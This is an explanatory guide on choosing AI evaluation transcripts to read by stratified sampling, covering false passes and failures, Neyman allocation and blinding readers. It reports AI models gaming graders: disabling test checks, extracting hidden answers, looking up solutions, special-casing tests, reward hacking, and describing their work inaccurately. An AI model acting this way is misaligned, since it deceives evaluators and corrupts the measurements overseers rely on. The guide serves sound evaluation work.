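# Choosing which AI evaluation transcripts to read: stratified sampling by score, variance and closeness to a threshold

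## Why evaluators choose which transcripts to read by score

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a model a set of problems and score its work. The public usually sees one number, such as the share of problems the model solved. Evaluators also read some of the transcripts, which are detailed records of what the model did, to check whether the scores are misleading. There are often thousands of transcripts, too many to read them all, so evaluators commonly sort them into groups by score and read some from each group. Statisticians call each group a stratum (plural strata) and the method stratified sampling.

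Suppose that in an evaluation, a model has to repair a program that sorts dates in the wrong order. This problem is one task, and each of the model's four tries at it is an attempt. Every attempt leaves a transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it ran (its tool calls), their output and the result. A grader then assigns the score. Here the grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the repaired code gives the right output. Other evaluations use a rule that compares the answer with a reference, or a second language model as judge. The pass mark is the score an attempt needs to pass, and in this case the code has to pass every test.

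In the first attempt, the model finds the bug and fixes it. In the second, it gives up on the bug and edits the test file to turn off the failing check. In the third, it writes a correct fix, but the tests crash because the testing machine lacks a software package. In the fourth, it never finds the bug. The grader records two passes and two failures, a pass rate of 50%. The model did solve the task in two of the four attempts, so the pass rate is right, but only because the wrong pass in the second attempt cancels out the wrong failure in the third.

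### False passes and false failures

| | The model did what the task tests | The model did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded pass** | True pass (attempt 1) | False pass (attempt 2) |
| **Recorded failure** | False failure (attempt 3) | True failure (attempt 4) |

A false pass is an attempt that the grader scored as a pass although the model did not do what the task was for. A false failure is an attempt that the grader scored as a failure for a reason other than a lack of the ability being tested. This definition of a false failure is slightly wider than the one in the table because it also includes attempts at tasks that no model could have completed and attempts in which the model refused to start, neither of which is evidence about what the model can do.

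Both errors occur in practice. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks (published sets of tasks) for models that operate websites and desktop software. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One broken task, for example, asked for the battery level of a machine with no battery data. Because the audit included only recorded failures, it covers only the bottom row of the table and, as they point out, gives no estimate of false passes.

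Evidence for the top row comes from a search by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that models succeeded by cheating in between 0.1% and 4.8% of transcripts, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. These figures are lower bounds. On one set of software-repair tasks, some models had disabled the checks inside the unit tests, much like the second attempt above.

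Errors like these can change a headline result substantially. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark where a model handles requests from simulated airline customers. In some, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbade. The usual score on this benchmark is the share of tasks that a model completes on every attempt, in this case all five. The average score across 13 models was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. These averages imply that the faulty tasks added almost nothing to the score, however capable the models were.

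Transcripts also contain information that a correct score leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding model that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the codebase. Both are true failures, so they count the same in a pass rate.

A benchmark exists to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether a model that succeeded would still succeed after a small change in the environment or the tools. They can learn this from the model's behaviour across attempts, but not from a list of passes. Some people object that only outcomes matter, so evaluators shouldn't prescribe how a model reaches the right result, even if nobody foresaw its route. Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" principle and reply that it confuses evaluation with deployment.

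The reply works well for shortcuts like the one that METR (2026), an independent evaluator, saw in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and real work rarely includes a hidden answer to find. The reply works less well when the shortcut would also succeed outside the test. Hamin and Edelman count it as cheating when a model crashes a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, but both methods crash the server. Whether that is a false pass depends on what the task was supposed to measure, which evaluators should decide before they start reading.

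The answer can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR summarises ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled human) that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Even if one accepts the objection, it applies only to passes and gives no reason to leave false failures alone.

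### Current recommendations for choosing transcripts

Reading transcripts is slow. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many are over 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, and fifty of them fill most of a working week. Specialised subjects also need readers who know the field. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, the people who had written the tasks read the attempts, and a second group of reviewers checked their reports against the transcripts. They found that nine of 168 attempts had been wrongly marked as failures, and concluded that finding such cases takes both time and expertise in the field.

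Evaluators can read fewer transcripts, but they still have to read some. Asking the model is a poor substitute for reading, because in the experiments behind UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read each one, so it used a scanner, which is an automated method (often a language model with written criteria) for labelling transcripts. But scanners also make mistakes, and people have to read transcripts to catch them.

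The fullest advice on which ones to read comes from Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide whose authors work at UK AISI, CAISI, METR, Princeton and several other organisations. Where scores already exist, they suggest using them to pick transcripts. Their list comes with little explanation, but each kind of selection has a fairly clear use:

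- Transcripts from each score category, such as pass and fail, let readers check both rows of the table above.
- Transcripts from tasks on which the evaluators expected the model to succeed can expose a broken task or a missing tool behind a surprising failure.
- Tasks whose scores vary widely across repeated attempts let readers set a pass beside a failure at the same problem and look for what made the difference.
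- Extremely high scores are a place to look for shortcuts, and extremely low ones for attempts that broke down before the model could show anything.
- Attempts that barely passed or barely failed show whether a small grading error could have reversed the verdict.
- Rare categories that matter need a higher sampling rate than their share of the data, or the readers will see too few of them to learn anything.

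The guide's example of the last of these is a chatbot where 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis. A random sample of 40 conversations would contain about two of these.

"Near-threshold" can describe a single attempt that scores close to the pass mark, which is what Dubois and colleagues mean, or an overall result close to a decision threshold. An evaluation may have a decision threshold, which is the overall result at which its verdict about a model changes, for example from "needs no extra safeguards" to "needs them". A model's overall result can be at the decision threshold even when none of its attempts scored close to the pass mark.

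The guide also lists signs other than score, such as transcript length, error messages and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Evaluators can combine these with the score. For example, a short transcript, unremarkable in itself, deserves a look if it passed a hard task.

Other official advice emphasises failures. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly" those of failed runs or anomalous outputs. It separately warns that models may exploit loopholes and suggests using scanners to catch them. But an evaluator who followed only the reading advice would spend most of their time on failed runs and could miss a well-executed false pass, which needn't look anomalous.

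The evidence that selecting transcripts by score works is thin, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this. They present their steps as a collection of current practice and write that much of what the field knows comes from "informal experiments and anecdotal experience". They call for studies that compare strategies for analysing transcripts. Their guide contains no trial comparing how many errors readers found when they sampled by score and when they sampled at random. The case for sampling by score rests on a sound but limited argument from probability and on the experience of professional evaluators.

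### Discovery and estimation

Dubois and colleagues treat this kind of reading as exploration, and warn that exploration alone isn't rigorous evidence. This is because people read transcripts for two purposes, which require different kinds of samples.

Discovery means finding out that a problem exists, and one transcript can be enough. If an attempt shows a model editing the test file, the evaluators know that the loophole is open and can close it, however they found the transcript. So they can choose transcripts by following hunches, sorting by length, or reading whatever a colleague found odd.

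Estimation means measuring the problem's base rate, the share of all attempts that show it, including the ones nobody read. To do this, evaluators have to know each transcript's inclusion probability, the chance it had of entering the sample. They don't know that probability if they picked the transcripts on a hunch.

Kirgis and colleagues note that the burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous act, such as a coding model deleting a database, may need only a few confirmed incidents. With so few, reviewers can easily remove false alarms by hand, so the search should above all avoid misses. Someone who wants to claim that a behaviour makes success more or less likely has to limit both misses and false alarms, because either can bias the result.

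The UK AISI study went from discovering a problem to measuring how common it was. The researchers first read a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed, among other things, that one model kept refusing to do the work. This selection gave little indication of how often the model refused. They then ran programs over the full set and found that about 30% of that model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of a refusal. The model had therefore not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and UK AISI acknowledged that the evaluation could not show whether it was able to solve those tasks.

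Refusals were easier for the researchers to measure because they repeat stock phrases that a program can count. Subtler problems lack such phrases. For those, the researchers wrote, a better protocol could include a sampling procedure that puts statistical bounds on how common a feature is.

### What strata add to a random sample

Take an evaluation with 1,000 attempts and 100 recorded passes, 10 of them false. The evaluators have time to read 50 transcripts. If they draw the 50 at random from the whole set, they can expect about five passes and, on average, half a false pass. The first false pass has 950 chances in 1,000 of landing among the unread transcripts, the second then has 949 in 999, and so on for all ten:

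950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.60

About 60% of the time, then, the readers will see no false pass at all. Now suppose that they draw 25 transcripts from the 100 passes alone. The same reasoning gives

75/100 × 74/99 × … × 66/91 ≈ 0.05

With half the reading, the chance of missing every false pass drops to about 5%.

False passes make up 1% of all attempts in this example, which is within the range Hamin and Edelman report. At 0.3%, their figure for a set of cybersecurity tasks called Cybench, only three of the 1,000 attempts would be false passes. A random sample of 50 attempts would miss all three about 86% of the time, and a sample of 25 passes would miss them about 42% of the time. Sampling by score helps at both rates, but at 0.3%, finding no false passes in a sample of 25 passes is only weak evidence that there are none.

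Reading more passes also means reading fewer failures, which makes false failures easier to miss. Suppose the evaluators draw their other 25 transcripts from the 900 recorded failures, 45 of which are false. They then have about a 27% chance of finding none of the false failures, compared with about 9% for the plain random sample, which would have included around 45 recorded failures. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether undetected false passes or undetected false failures would do more damage to the conclusion.

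When evaluators report what they found, they have to correct for how they chose the transcripts. The 25 passes they read will contain 2.5 false ones on average. That is 5% of the 50 transcripts read, five times the true base rate, because the evaluators read a larger share of the passes than of the failures. To recover the base rate, they weight each transcript by the number of attempts it represents. Each pass they read represents four attempts and each failure 36, so the average of 2.5 false passes becomes 10 in 1,000.

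## Defining the strata and dividing the reading time

To weight transcripts like this, evaluators have to know how many attempts each group contained and how they drew from it. They can easily arrange this before they start reading, but they often can't reconstruct it afterwards. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the question that the reading should answer.
2. List every attempt with its score.
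3. Choose the sampling unit, which is either the task or the attempt.
4. Define the strata.
5. Decide how many transcripts to read from each stratum.
6. Draw that many at random within each stratum.
7. Record every drawn transcript's inclusion probability, then start reading.

### The question, the list and the unit

The question the reading is meant to answer determines which strata are useful. Kirgis and colleagues put this question first among their four principles and offer three options, which are whether the score reflects the model's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, and whether the model did anything dangerous during the task. Someone checking whether cheating inflated a pass rate can spend nearly all their time on passes, but someone looking for dangerous actions needs to read both passes and failures, because a model can delete a database whether or not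 it passes the task.

The list has to include every attempt that counted towards the headline score. Evaluators like to clean their data first, and in their worked example Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before reading anything. That makes sense for studying how a model behaves over a whole attempt. But if an attempt crashed and the headline score counts it as a failure, it may well be a false failure, and deleting it means nobody will read it. A useful check from the same example is to confirm that every combination of model and evaluation has the same number of attempts.

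The attempt is the natural unit for problems that occur in single attempts, such as a model editing a test file on one try out of ten, and the task is the natural unit for faults that affect every attempt at it, such as a wrong answer key. The example evaluation in Dubois and colleagues has 40 tasks with ten attempts each. Suppose ten of the tasks have a wrong answer key, which any one transcript would reveal. An evaluator who reads all ten attempts at four randomly chosen tasks has a 30% chance of seeing no faulty task. Reading one attempt at each of the 40 tasks takes the same amount of reading and reveals all ten faulty ones.

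The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934) gave the general form of this advice in the paper that set out much of the theory of stratified sampling. He thought it much safer to draw many small units than a few large ones, because people in the same district tend to resemble each other. He compared the choice to betting £100 at even odds. Nobody can predict the result of a single £100 bet, but someone who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of not winning or losing more than £15 or £20.

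If the reading is spread over many tasks, readers have to learn a new task for almost every transcript. As a compromise, evaluators can draw some of the tasks and then a few attempts at each. An attempt's inclusion probability is then the chance that its task is drawn multiplied by the chance that the attempt is drawn from that task. If evaluators draw 20 of the 40 tasks and two of the ten attempts at each, this probability is 20/40 × 2/10 = 0.1.

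### Groups that overlap

Passes and failures don't overlap, but the other score-based groups do. A failure can be close to the pass mark and belong to a task whose scores vary widely between attempts. If evaluators draw from both groups as though they were separate, this failure has two chances of being selected, and a weight that reflects only one of them is wrong.

One remedy is to divide the attempts into cells that don't overlap. Failures would fall into four cells, depending on whether the score is near or far from the pass mark and whether the task has high or low variance. Each attempt then belongs to exactly one cell, and its inclusion probability is the number of attempts drawn from that cell divided by the number in it. But three yes-or-no distinctions make eight cells, so 100 readings come to about 12 per cell, and some cells may hold only two or three attempts. Evaluators can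 merge a tiny cell with the most similar one. They can also rank the groups and put each attempt in the first one it fits.

The other remedy is to let the groups overlap, make an independent random draw from each, and combine the chances. If a transcript has chance *a* of selection in one draw and chance *b* in the other, both draws miss it with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Its inclusion probability is therefore

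1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose evaluators draw 20 of the 100 failures near the pass mark and 30 of the 300 attempts at high-variance tasks. Then *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1. A failure in both groups has an inclusion probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, so it gets a weight of about 3.6. A failure in only the first group has an inclusion probability of 0.2 and a weight of 5. If evaluators gave both kinds of failure a weight of 5, they would overcount failures in both groups by 40% on average.

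This works only if the second draw is independent of the first. If both draws pick the same transcript, evaluators read and count it once and don't draw a replacement. They also have to check whether every selected transcript belongs to each group, whichever draw it came from. For a third group, they multiply by another factor, (1 − *c*), inside the formula, so this method works better than cells when there are many groups.

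Some groups are small enough to read in full. If evaluators decide in advance to read all six of the highest-scoring attempts, each has an inclusion probability of 1 and a weight of 1. Transcripts that readers add halfway through because something looked odd can help with discovery but should not be included in the estimate.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Suppose an evaluation has 300 passes and 700 failures, and the evaluators have time to read 100 transcripts. From earlier audits, they suspect that 20% of the passes and 5% of the failures are wrong. That would mean 60 false passes and 35 false failures, an overall grading error rate of 9.5%.

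Under proportional allocation, they read the same fraction of each stratum, which gives 30 passes and 70 failures. Under equal allocation, they read 50 of each. A third rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of readings proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the transcripts in it differ. When each transcript is either wrong or right and a share *p* of them are wrong, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is largest when half are wrong and zero when all are alike, in which case one reading would reveal everything about the stratum. Here,

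passes: 300 × √(0.20 × 0.80) = 300 × 0.40 = 120

failures: 700 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 700 × 0.218 ≈ 153

The passes get 120/(120 + 153), or 44%, of the readings. That makes 44 passes and 56 failures.

Neyman derived the rule in his 1934 paper, which also describes its use in a survey of the Polish working class. Some districts had many workers and others almost none, so the surveyors adjusted how many districts they drew from each stratum. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives a formula that shows why the rule works. For a stratum of size *N* and standard deviation *S*, from which evaluators have already read *n* transcripts, the benefit of reading one more is proportional to (*NS*)²/(*n*(*n* + 1)). After 30 passes and 70 failures, this is about 15.5 for another pass and 4.7 for another failure, so the evaluators should have read more passes. After 44 passes and 56 failures, it is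 about 7.3 for both, so moving a reading from one stratum to the other would gain nothing.

The same paper covers transcripts that take different amounts of time to read. Evaluators then divide each stratum's *NS* by the square root of the time it takes to read one of its transcripts. If a pass took four times as long to read as a failure, the best plan would be to read about two passes for every five failures, instead of about four.

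The next table compares these rules with a simple random sample of 100 attempts and with a plan that reserves 25 readings for each stratum and divides the other 50 proportionally. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, given here in percentage points.

| Plan | Passes read | Failures read | Standard error, overall error rate | Standard error, share of passes that are false | Standard error, share of failures that are false | Overall standard error if the suspected rates are the wrong way round |
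|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 30 | about 70 | 2.93 | about 7.3 | about 2.6 | 3.62 |
| Proportional | 30 | 70 | 2.85 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 3.55 |
| Neyman | 44 | 56 | 2.73 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 3.87 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 2.74 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 4.07 |
| 25 each, rest proportional | 40 | 60 | 2.73 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.76 |

The Neyman figure comes from adding the two strata's contributions, √(0.3² × 0.16/44 + 0.7² × 0.0475/56) ≈ 0.027, and the one for simple random sampling is √(0.095 × 0.905/100) ≈ 0.029. (A correction for reading a tenth of the whole set would lower every overall figure in that column by about 0.15 points.)

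With 100 readings, Neyman allocation lowers the standard error of the overall error rate by about 0.2 percentage points compared with a simple random sample, which would need about 116 readings to match it. The gain is small because the score is a weak predictor of whether the grader was wrong. The grader is right on 80% of passes and 95% of failures, so most grades in both strata are correct. If 90% of the passes and 1% of the failures were wrong, proportional allocation would match a simple random sample about six times as large.

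Stratifying helps more with coverage, because an evaluator who sets aside ten readings for a group is certain to get ten. In a simple random sample, the number of passes could easily fall anywhere from 21 to 39 by chance, and a small group may not appear at all.

Morikawa and colleagues warn that an allocation rule that only minimises the error of an average may leave few readings for a stratum that varies little or has little weight, even when that stratum matters for safety. They recommend setting a minimum quota for each stratum and reporting how many readings each one got. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, make a similar argument about systems that retrieve documents for a language model. Overall scores can hide systematic failures, so they build strata to make sure the test covers them.

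A stratum with a low error rate can still be worth reading. Neyman discussed a stratum in which only 5% of people were workers, beside another with 60%. He advised against always dropping the first, because a large stratum with a low percentage may contain just as many workers, and their family conditions may be quite different. In the example, only 5% of the failures are wrong, but those account for 35 of the 95 errors, and errors caused by a crashed test have little in common with errors caused by a model that cheats.

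### When the suspected rates are wrong

Neyman allocation depends on numbers that evaluators don't have until they have read the transcripts. The last column of the table shows the results if they guessed the two rates the wrong way round, and in fact 5% of passes and 20% of failures are wrong. The Neyman plan then does worse than a simple random sample, at 3.87 points against 3.62, and equal allocation does worse still. Neyman himself wrote that when researchers can't say in advance what they will want to measure, a wrong adjustment may do more harm than none, and proportional sampling is the best general advice.

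A small pilot doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the evaluators read five failures to estimate the error rate. If the true rate is 5%, they will find no errors about 77% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula allocates all the remaining reading to the passes.

Morikawa and colleagues tested allocation rules on online comments that a classifier had labelled, sorted into five strata by the classifier's confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31.2% of the least confident fifth and 2.1% of the most confident. One rule kept updating its estimates from a small pilot and always sampled where the apparent benefit was greatest. Its squared error was up to 33.6 times that of ideal Neyman allocation. Given 2,000 labels, it used 1,506 on the least confident stratum, where the ideal was 703. In a simulation with rarer errors, the rule's squared error reached 78.8 times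 the ideal. The squared error of equal allocation, which needs no estimates, never exceeded 1.21 times the ideal on the comments or 1.49 times in the simulation.

Their own method accounts for uncertainty in the early estimates, and came within about 8% of the ideal on the comments. But the choice of each item depends on the result of the previous one, which is awkward when several people read long transcripts at the same time.

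The plan in the last row of the table is a simpler way to protect against wrong guesses about the rates. It is as precise as Neyman allocation, to two decimal places, if the suspected rates are right, and it loses less precision if they are wrong. It also guarantees 25 readings in each stratum. This seems the better default for most transcript reading, with extra readings for any stratum on which the verdict depends.

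### Gains in practice

Evaluators of other systems have measured how much stratified sampling saves. They usually grouped items by a model's confidence rather than by the scores of attempts, and they were estimating a system's accuracy rather than a grader's error rate. Their results are therefore only a rough guide to the savings when choosing transcripts to read.

In *Optimizing Speech Recognition Evaluation Using Stratified Sampling*, Pylkkönen, Drugman and Bisani (2016) used about 90,000 recordings from a German voice search service. By grouping the recordings by the recogniser's confidence, they matched the precision of random sampling with about 30% fewer recordings. Most of the gain came from stratifying rather than from the choice of allocation. With 10,000 recordings and ten strata, random sampling estimated the error rate to within 4.7% of its value, proportional allocation to within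 3.9% and Neyman allocation to within 3.6%. Grouping by background noise and pitch instead brought no gain. Noisy recordings did have more errors on average, but most errors occurred in recordings with ordinary levels of both noise and pitch.

The gains from stratified sampling vary widely between datasets. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated how accurately a model classified images. Stratified sampling saved no labels over simple random sampling on one dataset and needed about a tenth as many on another. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling, in one case because it gave too few labels to a stratum where the model looked reliable but wasn't. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default, as Neyman had 90 years earlier.

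For language models the savings have been moderate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small model answer each benchmark question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. They then estimated a larger model's accuracy from a sample of each group. On four benchmarks they needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than with random sampling. On one of these, the squared error was 91.4% of the random-sampling error with proportional allocation, 90.9% with equal allocation and 83.7% with their approximate Neyman rule. It was 82.8% with the true standard deviations, which nobody would have in practice. Five strata worked better than two, three or eight. With two, easy and hard questions shared a group, and with eight there were too few labels in each.

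Liu and colleagues guarded against bad guesses by adding 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. That is a large addition, since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no quantity can't exceed 0.5. In the example with 300 passes, their formula would allocate 34 passes and 66 failures to the sample, which is close to proportional.

More elaborate methods don't reliably beat a simple stratified sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested a method that uses automatic scores to choose which outputs people should rate. With about 250 ratings, it was more accurate than the same procedure with uniform sampling for 18 of 19 systems, but more accurate than a proportional sample stratified by those scores for only four.

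Uneven allocation helps most when an automatic judge is much more reliable in some strata than in others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that evaluators can save up to 12.9% of human reviews by assigning fewer of them to the strata where the judge is reliable. This maximum applies when the judge's labels explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other.

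*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with a ready-made stratified sampler that offers proportional and Neyman allocation. For Neyman allocation, it calculates each stratum's standard deviation from automatic labels. If an evaluator stratifies by pass and fail and also supplies the pass or fail result as the automatic label, all the labels within a stratum are identical. Both standard deviations are then zero, and the rule can't determine how to divide the reading time. In that case, the labels have to come from another source, such as a scanner that marks suspicious transcripts.

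### What 25 clean readings show

Suppose readers check 25 of the 700 failures and find that the grader was right every time. If a share *p* of the failures had been misgraded, the chance of finding no errors in 25 transcripts would be about (1 − *p*)²⁵. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 11.3%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 11% of the failures are misgraded. That still allows for 77 false failures, more than twice the 35 they suspected.

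Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons who have seen no complications in *n* operations to take 3/*n* as the upper limit of the risk. This shortcut gives 12% for 25 readings, slightly above the exact figure because it is meant for more than 30 cases.

The limit falls slowly as the sample grows. In a large stratum, it takes 59 clean readings to rule out an error rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%. Evaluators can use this to set the sample size. If their verdict would hold with up to 10% of the passes false, they need to read at least 29 passes, and more if they expect to find any errors. All these figures assume that readers catch every error. A reader who misses half of them could find no errors in 25 transcripts even when the true rate is about 20%.

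### A purely random stratum

Evaluators who read only extreme scores, high-variance tasks and results near the pass mark leave out most ordinary attempts. A typical failure on a task that the model always fails would have an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting the sample afterwards can't correct for that. So it is worth setting aside some of the reading, perhaps 20 transcripts in 100, for a random draw from the whole list.

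In a set of 1,000 attempts, this draw gives every attempt an inclusion probability of at least 0.02. It counts as one more independent draw in the formula for overlapping groups, so a failure near the pass mark whose chance of inclusion was 0.2 now has a chance of 1 − 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.216. However, some weights become large. An ordinary attempt that can enter the sample only through this draw represents 50 attempts, so one error there can shift the whole estimate.

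The random stratum also gives readers a chance of finding problems that nobody anticipated when defining the strata. With 20 readings, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affects 10% of attempts, but only an 18% chance if it affects 1%. The random stratum remains useful for later questions that the other strata may not suit.

A random stratum is less important when the other strata already cover every attempt, as passes and failures do together. It can still expose a serious mistake in the weights, because its unweighted error rate should roughly match the weighted estimate from the other strata. With 20 readings, the standard error in the example above is more than six percentage points, so only a large gap suggests a mistake.

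### Hiding the score and the stratum from readers

A reader who knows that an attempt passed may look for cheating, and one who knows that it failed may look for the model's mistake and stop there. Either way, the score influences the reading that is supposed to check it. Knowing the stratum also influences the reading, because someone who opens a transcript from a folder of suspiciously short passes already half expects to find a shortcut.

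In their study of the airline benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues gave language model judges the full instructions, the transcript, the submitted answer and the reference answer, but not the grader's result. The judges assessed whether the answer should count as correct, and the researchers then checked each question by hand.

Human readers can work in the same way. Someone who won't do the reading removes the scores, shuffles the transcripts from all the strata together and gives them neutral numbers. The readers decide whether the model did what the task tests and write down their verdict before they see the score and the grader's output. They often need that output to work out why the grader went wrong. If they then change their verdict, they should keep both versions.

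Evaluators can't always hide the score from readers. Many coding transcripts end with the test results, and in some security tasks the model gets immediate feedback on whether its answer was right. Cutting those lines can also remove evidence of a crashed test or a disabled check. When the score has to stay visible, evaluators can still hide the stratum and note which verdicts came from readers who knew the score.

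## Reading attempts that passed

A grader checks only part of what the evaluators care about, so a pass can mislead in several ways:

- The model found the answer instead of working it out, either online or in a file that the evaluators had left in the test environment by accident.
- The model satisfied the grader without doing the task, for example by removing a check that the faulty code kept failing.
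- The model tried to do the task properly, but its solution is wrong or incomplete and the tests are too weak to expose this.
- The solution works, but nobody would use it, perhaps because the code is too messy to maintain.

Hamin and Edelman call looking up answers "solution contamination" and tricking the grader "grader gaming". Both produce false passes, and so do weak tests. An unusable solution that passes is a false pass only if the evaluators wanted to know whether the model can do usable work.

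### Questions to ask of a passing transcript

Readers need the task's instructions, the grader's tests and a reference solution alongside the transcript. Without the reference solution, they may not recognise an unusual route, or may mistake a legitimate one for cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a scanner that wrongly flagged some legitimate solutions to security tasks. The scanner became much more reliable once CAISI supplied write-ups of the intended solutions.

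With these materials, a reader can ask:

1. Where did the answer first appear? The reader can trace the submitted answer back through the transcript. If it first turns up in a web page or a stray configuration file, the model probably didn't work it out.
2. What did the model change? In a coding task, the reader compares the final code with the original and looks for missing checks or special cases that match the tests.
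3. Would the solution work on inputs that the tests leave out? The transcript often can't settle this, so the reader may have to run the code on a few more inputs.
4. Does the model's description of its work match the work?
5. If the model tried a shortcut, did the pass depend on it?
6. Would the person who needs this work accept it?

The fourth question matters because a plausible description can mislead an experienced reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes skimming attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. Based on the model's description of its work, peralice first assumed that the grader had bugs. But the numbers in the description differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did.

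A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it cheated. UK AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Readers should therefore spend most of their time on the commands the model ran and the files it changed.

The fifth question matters because most attempts to cheat fail. All 14 models in one part of CAISI's review tried to guess the secret strings that serve as answers on Cybench, and none guessed right. Five of the same models edited test files in a software-repair benchmark, but the edits had no effect because the benchmark restores the tests before grading. A model that edited the tests and passed may therefore have fixed the bug properly.

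The rate of attempted cheating is a poor estimate of the rate of false passes. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, in The Decoder, puts the rate of attempted cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1% in UK AISI's study. But UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

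### CAISI's search for successful cheating

CAISI ran its scanner over transcripts it had collected for other purposes. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models reviewed each transcript and gave every suspected case of cheating a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the cases with an average score of at least 5. A separate flag marked cheating that had directly produced a successful solution, and people then checked each success CAISI reported.

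| Benchmark | How the models cheated | Models (confirmed cases) | Share of all transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: find a secret string by breaking into a system or studying its files | Found the string or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix real bugs in open-source software | Looked up a newer version of the code | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks from the code or added special cases for the tests | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
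| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version): exploit a known vulnerability | Caused the required effect without using the vulnerability | Several, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 | 4.8% |

These percentages are shares of all transcripts, including failures, so false passes make up a larger share of the passes. For example, if models had passed 20% of their attempts on CVE-Bench, false passes would be 4.8% of all transcripts but 24% of the passes.

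The percentages also average over models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had one attempt from each of five models at each of 498 tasks. All five cases of removed checks or special-case code came from o4-mini, so that model's rate was 1.0%, five times the rate in the table. An evaluator who wants to compare models should therefore treat each model's passes as a separate stratum.

On CVE-Bench, which had only 15 tasks, the cheating was concentrated in particular tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same ones. Reading one passing attempt from every task is a good way to find these loopholes, as it is for wrong answer keys.

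All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and rates for newer ones vary widely. The security startup Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios for reward hacking, its term for exploiting loopholes to score well without solving the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

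The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line saying that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. A rate from an earlier audit, with another model or another prompt, is therefore a weak basis for deciding how many passing attempts to read.

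### METR's review of passing patches

CAISI found successful cheating in well under 1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. Solutions that pass the tests but fall short in other ways are far more common on the same benchmark. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed patches (sets of code changes) from five AI models.

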